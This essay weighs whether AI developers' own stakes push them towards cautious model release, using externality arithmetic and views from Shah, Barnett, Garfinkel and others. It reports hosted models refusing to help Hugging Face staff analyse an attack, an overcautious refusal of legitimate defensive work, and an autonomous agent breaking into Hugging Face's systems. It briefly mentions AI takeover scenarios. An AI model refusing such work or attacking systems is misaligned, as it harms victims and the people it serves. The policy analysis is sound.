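# Do AI developers' own stakes give them enough reason to be cautious about releasing models?

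## What does a developer decide when it releases a model, and who bears the consequences?

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains an AI model and decides who may use it and how. Most of the consequences of that decision fall on other people. A model that writes software can save a hospital's IT department weeks of work or help a criminal break into the hospital's records, and little of either the gain or the loss reaches the developer. How far governments can leave such decisions to companies depends on whether a company's own stakes push it towards the choice that is best for everyone. Some people think they largely do, because executives would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else, fear lawsuits and new laws, and employ staff who care about safety. Others reply that developers give too little weight to unlikely disasters, that competition forces them to release models,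 and that the least worried company ends up deciding for everyone.

### From hosted access to published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input into an answer, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. So the developer's main choice in a release is who gets a copy of the weights.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges a developer's options on a scale. A company can keep a model entirely to itself. It can offer hosted access, where the model runs on the company's servers and customers use it through an app or send it requests from their own software. Or it can make an open-weight release, publishing the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models open source, though *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel,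 2025) points out that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code. The omission makes little difference to the risk of harm, because others can adapt the model with the weights alone.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to selected users and later to the public. OpenAI planned to do this with Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by a wider circle of defenders. Early access gives defenders a chance to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

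A staged release can end in hosted access, as with Astra, or in published weights. The Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights last, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of the weights of its largest version, but only eleven days for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

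Publishing the weights is the only one of these steps that a developer cannot reverse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, or shut the model down. The host can do none of this with a copy that somebody has downloaded. Websites that distribute models can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. The built-in safeguards are also fragile. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. A company that starts with hosted access, by contrast, can still publish the weights later.

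The contrast between hosted and downloadable models is a little less sharp in practice. Users do trick hosted models into answering requests they should refuse, thieves may steal weights that a company meant to keep, and shutting a model down doesn't undo an attack it has already assisted. Also, not everyone who can download a model can run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3. A hospital or a lone criminal without that hardware gets little from the weights directly, though either could pay somebody who has it.

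### Who decides

At the two large American developers whose written rules are public in some detail, a few executives decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, refers to the same arrangement.

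Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, jointly make the final decision on risk assessments and the deployment plans that depend on them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the company thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its own model adds little to that risk.

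A developer's "own stakes" are therefore of two kinds. The company can lose money, customers and its freedom to operate. The few people who decide whether to release a model can bear those losses indirectly, through their shares and careers, and can also lose their lives.

### Costs that fall on others

Economists call a cost or benefit of a decision an externality when it falls on people who are not party to the decision. Suppose a factory saves $1 million a year by emptying its waste into a river, which kills fish worth $3 million. If other people own all the fishing rights, the factory's owner gains by polluting, although the river valley as a whole loses $2 million. If the owner held a tenth of the rights, polluting would cost the owner $300,000, which is a real deterrent but still less than the $1 million saved. The owner would need more than a third of the rights to be better off not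 polluting.

Commey puts a developer's position in the same terms. For each release option *r*, a private laboratory would maximise

U(*r*) = π(*r*) − χ · J(*r*)

Here π is the profit from that option, and J is the discounted harm, meaning the harm that society can expect from the release, added up over time with later harm counting for less. At Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35 a year, harm five years off counts for about 17 percent of its full size. The internalised share, χ (chi), is the fraction of the harm that the developer bears or expects to pay for. It corresponds to the owner's tenth of the fishing rights.

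Society's ranking of the same options uses a different sum. With Commey's integral split into its parts, it is

W(*r*) = B(*r*) − J(*r*) − I(*r*)

B is the discounted benefit to everybody, including privacy, competition and local control as well as useful work. All of the harm J now counts. I is a one-time loss that covers only the effects of a release being permanent, such as never being able to recall the weights. Unlike the developer's sum, this one leaves out profit and includes I, so even a developer that bore all of J could rank the options wrongly.

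The two rankings can differ. In a made-up example, a developer bears 5 percent of the harm from its model and expects to earn somewhat more by publishing the weights, because many users will build products around them.

| | Hosted access | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Profit to the developer | 100 | 130 |
| Discounted harm | 50 | 400 |
| Part of the harm the developer bears (5%) | 2.5 | 20 |
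| **Developer's total** | **97.5** | **110** |
| Discounted benefit to everybody | 300 | 450 |
| Loss from irreversibility | 0 | 50 |
| **Society's total** | **250** | **0** |

The developer publishes. Society would have been better off by 250 with hosted access.

Publishing the weights brings the developer 30 more in profit and adds 350 in harm, so it would have to bear about 8.6 percent of the harm (30 divided by 350) before it chose differently. The required share shrinks as the possible harm grows. If open-weight release threatened harm of 4,000 instead of 400, less than 1 percent would be enough. This arithmetic supports people who trust developers' self-interest, but it works only if the developer estimates the harm correctly and discounts the future no more steeply than society does. Commey uses the same estimate of harm and the same discount rate for the developer and society.

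### Too much release, or too little

A developer can also err in the other direction, by keeping a model hosted when open release would be better for society. Suppose the developer has a subscription business, and publishing the model would cut its profit from 100 to 40. Suppose also that the open model would bring total benefits of 500 to everybody, with harm of 120 and the same irreversible loss of 50. Society's total is now 330 for open release and 250 for hosted access, but the developer's own payoff is 34 for open release and 97.5 for hosted access, so it keeps the model on its servers. A larger internalised share would not help here, because the developer is ignoring other people's benefit. If it bore all of the harm, it would prefer hosted access by an even wider margin.

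Commey ties each error to a different kind of business. A seller of hosted access may withhold too much, because it earns subscriptions, collects usage data and keeps its customers dependent whether or not withholding the weights makes anyone safer. A firm that gains from wide adoption may release too much, because a free model can become the technical standard, attract compatible products and undercut a competitor's paid model, while the harm from misuse falls on third parties. Commey argues this from the incentives alone. The paper's formal results concern society's ranking, and nobody has measured how often either error occurs.

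One incident shows how restricted access can harm people who need a model's help. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial hosted models to help analyse the attack, the models refused because their safeguards treated the attacker's commands as offensive material. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. The case provides little evidence about developers' motives, since the refusals came from safety measures and not from a wish to protect revenue, but the people refused help were the victims of the attack.

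Caution and good incentives are therefore different things. A developer's incentives are adequate when its private ranking of release options matches their ranking by value to society closely enough that an outside authority, such as a regulator or licensing body, would add little. A company that never released anything could fail this test as badly as one that released everything. The developer's total gain or loss from an option need not equal society's, and choosing the worse of two options matters little when their value to society is nearly equal. Because regulators also make mistakes, the match between the rankings can be somewhat looser.

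Which option society should prefer is often unclear. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

- open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them;
- early access for defenders followed by open release, in 31.3 percent;
- permanent hosted or gated access, in 18.3 percent;
- open weights with minimal restrictions, in 6.8 percent.

These figures reflect the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control rose to 32.3 percent, almost as high as safeguarded open weights. The results also depend heavily on how soon attackers could get a similar model elsewhere. The exercise does show that no option is best in all circumstances, so a developer cannot meet the standard by following a fixed rule.

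### Three kinds of harm

A single internalised share is a simplification, because a developer's part in the harm depends heavily on what goes wrong.

The most extreme case is a loss of control that ends in human extinction. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which also covers many lesser accidents. In an extinction, the developer's executives would die with everyone else, making it a shared catastrophe in the full sense. In Commey's terms, the developer's share of the harm would still be minute, since a company of ten thousand people is little more than a millionth of humanity. The deterrent is that the person deciding whether to release the model would lose everything, including any use of the profit.

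The second kind is large-scale misuse by others, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the release of a biological weapon. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The developer bears only part of the consequences of such misuse. A pandemic might reach its executives, but an attack on a foreign city's water supply probably would not. That attack would affect the company mainly through lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to its reputation.

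A developer bears almost none of the cost of everyday harms spread across many victims. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, and note that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe these are. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each cost as much as a billion-dollar disaster, but no single fraud comes near OpenAI's threshold. Few victims could find out which model the fraudster used, and with open weights the developer usually cannot either.

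The three kinds also have different implications for the choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open-weight release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. Z.AI has a commercial interest in that judgement, and others might doubt it because nobody can switch off every copy of a published model. If that judgement is right, the fear of dying in a catastrophe is mostly relevant to whether to build and run a dangerous model at all. Publishing the weights mainly adds a risk of misuse, where the developer's personal stake is much smaller.

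## Why might a developer's own interests be enough?

A developer's reasons to be careful add up, so no single one has to be sufficient. In the earlier example, the developer earns 30 more by publishing its weights but adds 350 in harm, so it prefers hosted access once it bears about 8.6 percent of the harm. If lawsuits, lost customers and fines each put 3 percent of the harm back on the company, it bears 9 percent and keeps the model on its own servers, even if it cares only about its own interests. Executives who fear for their own survival and staff who object to a reckless release push it further in the same direction.

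### Why racing looks like a bad trade

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a simple version of the shared-catastrophe argument in his Alignment Newsletter. A developer that races a little faster gets a little more power over the future but makes human extinction a little more likely. Shah thinks this is a bad trade for each individual developer, because the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain. On this view, caution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If each developer wants to survive and sees the danger, they can all stay cautious without a treaty or any concern for strangers.

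Shah also said he would worry more if the danger were real but some developers still didn't believe in it when powerful systems arrived. He would worry more, too, if racing a little more made a developer much more likely to gain a decisive lead over everybody else, because the gain from racing would then no longer be small.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) records an extremely rough estimate by Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, that things would go well with about 90 percent probability even without extra effort from people who work on the long-term future. This is weak evidence for the shared-catastrophe argument, because Shah wrote that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that AI researchers would not ignore, and from finding the arguments for disaster inconclusive. He put the chance of doom at 70 percent if AI improved in one sudden jump, but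 he was much less confident in that figure.

### Externality or ignorance?

Five years later, a similar argument came up on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Barnes (2024) had introduced the charity Founders Pledge's guide for donors. The guide treated the harm from AI as an externality, like pollution or the failure of a large bank, and warned that competition tempts even well-meaning firms to cut corners.

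Matthew Barnett disagreed in a comment of 24 June 2024. He wrote that an existential risk falls on developers as well as everyone else, so it is unclear whether a fully rational and informed developer has any incentive to race dangerously. He accepted that AI has external costs, but argued that every technology does and that AI also has large external benefits. He saw ignorance as the main problem, since nobody can easily predict the effects of decades of widespread AI use. A developer might therefore act unwisely even with perfectly good incentives.

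If the problem is an externality, Barnett suggests a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect. If it is ignorance, he thinks the better remedy is to investigate how AI is likely to develop and affect the world. For example, a developer that bears 5 percent of the 350 in harm, and knows the true figure, expects to lose 17.5 and earn 30 by publishing, so it publishes. More research would not change that decision, but a tax of more than 12.5 on publication would.

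Suppose instead that the developer bears all the harm but believes the harm is only 20. It also publishes, expecting a net gain of 10, but has a net loss of 320. This developer would change its decision without a tax if somebody showed it the correct figure for the harm. A tax could also stop it, but only if the government had a better estimate of the harm than the developer did.

In practice, the externality may cause some of this ignorance, since a company that bears a twentieth of the harm has little reason to pay for research into how large the harm is. Barnett's argument about incentives also covers only the risks that developers themselves face, which leaves out everyday harms such as fraud.

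Barnett is fairly hopeful that developers will learn in time. In another comment on the guide, he argued that the first general AI systems will be too weak to overpower humanity, so developers will get many attempts to make such systems safe and will learn from each one. He concedes that society probably can't undo the wide adoption of AI, but says the same of electricity and the internet. His argument reasonably answers the claim that AI as a whole is uniquely irreversible. It is less reassuring about a single open-weight release, because a company that discovers a danger after publishing the weights can do little about it.

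### Who would use something so unsafe?

Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the EA Forum) considered the question from the user's perspective. If the risk of dying in a plane crash outweighs the value of flying, people won't fly. If it doesn't, they will, and on average they are better off, although some of them die. Either way, planes don't make the world worse. An unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if its accidents mainly hurt people who aren't using it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory.

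Even then, Garfinkel saw two reasons for hope. The less safe a technology is, the less anyone wants to develop or use it. And making it safer is largely an engineering problem that everyone has some incentive to solve, so he did not expect the danger to outsiders to last forever. Another forum user doubted the second point, having found in case studies of accidents such as Chernobyl that management, culture and maintenance were often as much to blame as the engineering.

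Garfinkel agreed that people sometimes have reason to use a disastrously unsafe technology, but thought this happens only when several conditions hold together. Each unit of the technology must benefit its user enough, at a small enough personal risk. It must also greatly endanger other people, and its safety must improve slowly. A published model meets some of these conditions more clearly than others.

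People who download a capable model pay no subscription, can keep private data on their own machines, and don't depend on a company that might withdraw the service. Hugging Face's investigators needed such a model when hosted models refused to help them. Criminals also benefit, because nobody monitors how they use a downloaded model.

People who misuse a model usually face little personal risk. Using a model to break into a hospital's network doesn't injure the intruder. The intruder may go to prison, but if they ran a downloaded copy of the model, the developer has no record of their requests to give the police.

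How much a release endangers other people depends on what the model can do. A model that writes passable marketing copy can do little damage, but one that finds unknown security flaws or gives real help with a dangerous pathogen could do a lot. Only the added harm is attributable to the release, and that may be modest if attackers can already get something similar elsewhere.

Downloaded copies of a model become safer slowly, because each copy improves only if its holder chooses to change it. Defenses outside the model can improve faster. Once software companies have repaired the flaws that a model can find, the same copy is less useful to an attacker. Garfinkel's optimism did not extend to cases where people lose the ability to modify a technology early on. He was thinking mainly of extinction, but a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much the same ability on a smaller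 scale.

For a powerful open-weight model, then, all four conditions could plausibly hold, though how much danger the release adds is the most open to dispute. Garfinkel's reassurance is also hard to apply here because it concerns accidents, and he worried more about technologies that do harm while working properly. When a criminal asks for malicious software and gets it, the model has worked properly. Misuse is the main danger that publishing weights adds, and it lies largely outside the cases in which he expected users' caution to protect everyone.

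The user who raised Chernobyl also thought that Garfinkel underrated competition, and gave an example from the Cold War. American officials kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air, knowingly accepting a risk of accidents in return for military readiness. Several bombers crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, though no crash set off a nuclear explosion. Denmark had a strong interest in stopping the flights over its territory, but it had no safer substitute to offer, and the United States ignored Denmark's declared nuclear-free zone. The United States eventually replaced the patrols with better missiles and submarines.

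Garfinkel agreed with much of this but thought weapons of mass destruction were a special case. They can prevent an invasion, so their owners will run unusually high risks to have them. They exist to harm other people, and engineers can't easily make them safe, because much of the danger is that somebody will decide to use them when they shouldn't. He found it easiest to see how AI could make the world permanently worse when he imagined systems resembling such weapons, and much harder when he imagined ordinary products that spread gradually. An advanced open-weight model can be both, since a travel company and a military hacking unit may use the same file.

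### The three ordinary incentives

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe how the market, liability and regulation give companies in other industries reasons to be careful. Customers who know a product is dangerous refuse to buy it or pay less for it, and accidents damage the maker's reputation. Courts make the company compensate people it has injured, and regulators require minimum standards. If the market worked well and everybody had perfect information, companies would invest the right amount in safety.

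The pharmaceutical industry gives some support to this view. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally keep lowering their safety standards to compete with each other. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies in established industries pay for more of the harm their failures cause, through some mixture of law, regulation and lost sales.

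They argue that AI companies have the same incentives in a weaker form. Most buyers cannot judge a complex model's safety any more than an airline passenger can judge aviation software. Waiting to see what goes wrong after release is a poor way for them to learn about irreversible failures. The developer may not know whether the model is safe either, because neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident company will spend too little on precautions. Barnett's problem of ignorance therefore also weakens the market pressure on developers to be careful.

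Market pressure gives a company less reason to protect people who aren't its customers. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger drivers, who can switch to another carmaker, but also pedestrians, who have no such choice. With AI, the affected non-customers may be even harder to identify. If synthetic text and pictures make everyone trust online sources a little less, a court would struggle to assign the loss to any one company. Lawsuits are also a weaker threat for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Regulators, meanwhile, have to understand a difficult technology whose makers can move abroad.

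Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI in 2019, but that is now out of date, since OpenAI writes some of its safety rules to satisfy Californian and European law. In a footnote that still applies, they accept that a company won't treat a widespread failure as an externality if the failure also hurts the company or its customers, but they add that the company might still give it too little weight.

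### Do customers pay for safety?

The market is the easiest of these incentives to model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes its effects when one company trains a model and others build products on it. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages an agency's reputation.

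The model has four steps. The provider decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets the size of the extra cost from accidents. The agency's own safety training is k, the provider's is n, and the model's original level of safety counts as 1. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for a travel agency than the agency's own. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer with training.

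Competition can make the agencies spend more on safety than is best for the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they have only moved. Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency values a small cost reduction more than the whole industry does by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

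where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their products are. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, and the agencies do at least some of the training themselves, the total amount of safety training is then about 53 percent higher than the amount that would maximise the industry's profit.

Industry profit is a narrow standard for judging whether that is too much caution, because it leaves out customers, who benefit when lower costs lead to cheaper holidays. When their gain is included, the same five agencies do about 3 percent too little safety training. They do too much by this wider standard only if their products are closer substitutes, with γ above roughly 0.59. The wider standard still leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents, which Tsoy adds in a separate extension.

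In the basic model, the provider loses nothing when a chatbot misbehaves, and it profits from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. It bears the whole cost of extra safety training but receives only part of the benefit, because it has to bargain for that fee. With a flat subscription, equal bargaining power and ρ at 0.5, it does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies are still doing some of their own. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so because each negotiates separately.

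In this case, the agencies make up for the missing training. Their chatbots end up just as safe, but at a higher cost, because each agency repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the agencies do no safety training, the result is less predictable, because competition among them also raises the fee they will pay for a safer model. Shifting part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes little, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees.

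Open weights weaken the market incentive further. If the agencies use a free model, they pay no fee that could reward its developer for additional safety training. Each agency does only as much safety training as is worthwhile for itself, and Tsoy finds that the total is generally lower than with a paid provider. A developer may have other reasons to make a free model safe, such as its reputation, but Tsoy's analysis does not include them.

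Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It gives good reason to expect a travel agency to pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but no reason to expect the agency to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers. A fraudster would pay extra for a model with fewer safeguards. Customers therefore push developers hardest to prevent the harms that customers themselves would suffer.

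### People who care anyway

Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They say they don't find this plausible, but they assume it to examine a bad case. People run these companies and work in them, and most people would prefer not to hurt anyone. Such motives usually favour safety and rarely count against it, so a prediction based on profit alone is probably too pessimistic.

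Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's team for the safety of artificial general intelligence, offered some evidence in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He said DeepMind had funded such a team since well before he joined, although nothing obliged it to. He was talking about his own employer, but the spending is real and hard to explain by short-term profit.

In 2019 Shah stressed that developers wouldn't want to risk extinction for a small advantage, but he now advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic. A new model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to fluency in many languages, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make something else worse. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, even when its staff know of many more. By Shah's account, a developer who sincerely wants to be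 careful can still leave much of the work undone.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed a 2026 open letter on being able to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and that Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories hoped to join other laboratories in work led by the American government on the tools needed for such pacing. They evidently care about the risk, but they don't seem to think that each company's own caution will be enough.

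## How far does the prospect of dying too deter a developer with no rivals?

Shah argues against racing because a developer would lose far more in a catastrophe than it could gain by moving faster. The protection this gives everyone else depends on how much more the developer would lose and how likely its leader thinks a catastrophe is. Even a developer with no competitors may accept some risk of dying if the reward is large enough.

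### Grace's 1 percent

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives the example of someone who must choose between deploying the largest AI model yet built and calling off the project. They believe that models above some unknown size threaten humanity, and they put the chance that this model is that large at 1 percent. Calling off the project would do huge damage to their career. They care a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career.

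Even if this person valued humanity's future as much as ten of their own careers, a 1 percent chance of losing it would be an expected loss of only a tenth of a career. They would lose more by cancelling the project, so they would deploy. If cancelling meant losing half their career, they would stop only if they valued humanity's future at more than fifty careers.

The example's weak point is the figure of ten. The person's own life is part of what they would lose, and many people would not trade their life for ten careers. But people do take such odds for work they care about. Two of the 135 Space Shuttle flights, about 1.5 percent, killed their crews, and astronauts kept volunteering after the first disaster.

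Grace also describes a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that handing resources to such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, but hires the AI lawyer to save money because one client's choice makes almost no difference. A developer with no rivals can't reason this way, because its decision may determine the outcome, but its investors can. In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), investors allow for their own exposure to a disaster that hits everyone, but they ignore how their investment changes its probability. Shareholders who fear a catastrophe may therefore still fund the developer.

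### The break-even risk

Suppose a release brings its decision-maker a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if it causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability p. A purely self-interested person releases the model when

(1 − p) · G > p · L

If k is the ratio of the loss to the gain, L/G, this is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + k)

A developer who weighs the catastrophe at 50 times the gain accepts a risk of up to 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A society that weighs it at 8,000 times its own gain accepts a risk of only up to 1 in 8,001, or about 0.0125 percent. The developer would therefore go ahead at nearly 160 times the highest risk society would accept.

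Both weights are invented, but converting them into time makes them easier to judge. If each person has 40 years left to live, the leader's weight of 50 means the release is worth nearly ten extra months of life to them, while the average person's weight of 8,000 means it is worth just under two extra days.

The two limits differ because the leader gains about 160 times as much from the release as the average person does, while facing the same risk of death. The number of people who would die doesn't explain the gap. If everyone on Earth gained the equivalent of ten months of life, as the leader does, society's gain and loss would both be eight billion times one person's, and society would accept the same 2 percent risk.

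*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a small version of this result, with two companies and a prize that goes almost entirely to whichever deploys first. If I is the cost of deploying, D the cost of ruin to each company and π the probability that deployment is safe, the leading company covers its own expected costs once the prize reaches

(I + (1 − π) · D) / π

For society, the prize has to reach

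(I + 2(1 − π) · D) / π

because the other company would be ruined as well. With I at 10, D at 1,000 and a 2 percent chance of ruin, the company is willing to deploy for a prize of about 31, while society should wait for 51. The company has counted its own ruin in full and still deploys too early.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Developer's weight | Risk it accepts | Society's weight | Risk society accepts | Gap |
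|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 2.0% | 8,000 | 0.0125% | 157 times |
| The leader's whole career depends on the release | 10 | 9.1% | 8,000 | 0.0125% | 727 times |
| The leader is already rich and gains little | 1,000 | 0.1% | 8,000 | 0.0125% | 8 times |
| The release is worth six months of life to everyone | 50 | 2.0% | 80 | 1.2% | 1.6 times |

The leader's gain is hard to estimate. Another billion dollars changes a billionaire's life little, which favours the third row, but money isn't the only reward. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. A leader who hopes for cures may accept more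 risk than one who only wants money, but other people would also benefit from the cures, so society would accept more risk too.

Society's weight is at least as contestable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 percent. He reasons that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. The mathematician Olle Häggström says only that his own figure is far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10 percent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if we count future generations, who could number 10 million billion. He is wary of basing a decision on calculations that multiply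 a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

A single weight for society also hides disagreement among its members. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that might gain or lose from a sudden leap in AI, even though total consumption rises either way. A sufficiently risk-averse household vetoes AI development. It accepts development if it can insure itself against being left out by trading claims on AI's gains in advance, provided that a veto would cost it little. How much risk people should accept therefore depends partly on whether they can expect a share of the gains.

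### Why unlikely disasters get too little weight

The analysis so far applies to a leader who knows the risk and gives a future disaster its full weight. In practice, even a leader who fears death can give such a disaster too little weight, for several reasons.

One is delay, because leaders have less reason to fear a disaster they expect to come later. In 2022 Grace thought that in many scenarios the disaster would come decades after the decisions that caused it, leaving plenty of time to enjoy the rewards. Such a long delay now looks less certain. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and that the possible damage would grow from there.

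A delay before the catastrophe matters more to an impatient leader. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average, though estimates vary enormously. Economists' models of whole economies typically use about 5 percent. If the catastrophe is five years away and the gain is immediate, the higher rate shrinks the leader's weight of 50 to 12 and raises the acceptable risk from 2 percent to 7.7 percent. The lower rate raises society's limit only from 0.0125 to 0.016 percent, so the ratio between the two limits triples.

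Growiec and Prettner's own argument is that the danger of extinction itself makes people impatient. In their model, a person has a chance *m* of dying individually each year and faces a chance *M* that humanity dies out. Someone who cares only about themselves multiplies the value of anything *t* years away by

(1 − m)^t · (1 − M)^t

With *m* at 2.5 percent and no danger of extinction, this person can expect about 40 more years. If *M* is 3 percent, they can expect only about 18, so they have less to lose. Their weight of 50 falls to 23, and they will accept a risk of about 4 percent from a release. Caring about one's descendants normally offsets the effect of individual mortality, but not that of extinction, which would kill the descendants too.

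This argument is strongest when the danger comes from sources the developer doesn't control. A developer with no rivals controls much of the danger from AI, and could regain some of the lost years by holding back. It therefore has less reason for fatalism than a company that expects someone else to build the dangerous model anyway.

The developer may not learn of the mistake from experience either. If each release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, the developer would still have an 82 percent chance of surviving ten releases, and might conclude that its methods were safe. After 35 releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Häggström makes this point against applying Aaronson's 2 percent to each new model separately. Growiec and Prettner add that people often dismiss extinction because it has never happened, although nobody would survive to learn from it if it did.

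People can also get used to a danger they do see. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, cite anaesthesia as an example in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. For more than two decades, anaesthetics killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. Anaesthetists apparently thought these deaths were unavoidable, until simple monitoring standards helped cut the rate a hundredfold.

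Yudkowsky and Soares put more emphasis on motivated reasoning, which means believing what you want to be true. Building advanced AI brings money, status and the hope of doing great good, while the harm lies in the future and the arguments that it will happen are complicated. They point out that inventors have often fooled themselves and been harmed as a result. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, gave himself lead poisoning while insisting that the product was safe. Such cases show that the fear of death doesn't reliably keep people honest with themselves, but we can't use them to work out how often it fails, because inventors who got frightened and stopped tend to be forgotten. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they are partly guessing about what AI executives think.

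The people who lead AI companies probably rate the danger lower than those who considered starting one and decided against it. Suppose ten people could each found such a company, and each would do so only if they thought the risk was below 2 percent. Their estimates run from 0.5 to 5 percent in steps of half a point. Three of them go ahead, and those three put the risk at 1 percent on average, while the whole group's average is 2.75 percent. None of the three has to be reckless or dishonest. Yudkowsky and Soares, who talked to many of the founders beforehand, believe that the people who took the danger most seriously didn't start AI companies.

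Selection can continue after a company is founded, since worried employees are the most likely to leave. Worry is common outside the companies' leadership. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. The contrast between researchers and company leaders is rough, because some leaders now want to slow down too.

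### What the leaders say

Low estimates of risk can't be the only thing that sets AI leaders apart, because several of them publicly warn of catastrophe. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has said about 20 percent, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, is much less worried. He calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

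Sam Altman of OpenAI described a worst case in 2023 in which it is "lights out for all of us". In September 2026 he wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). The same month, a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

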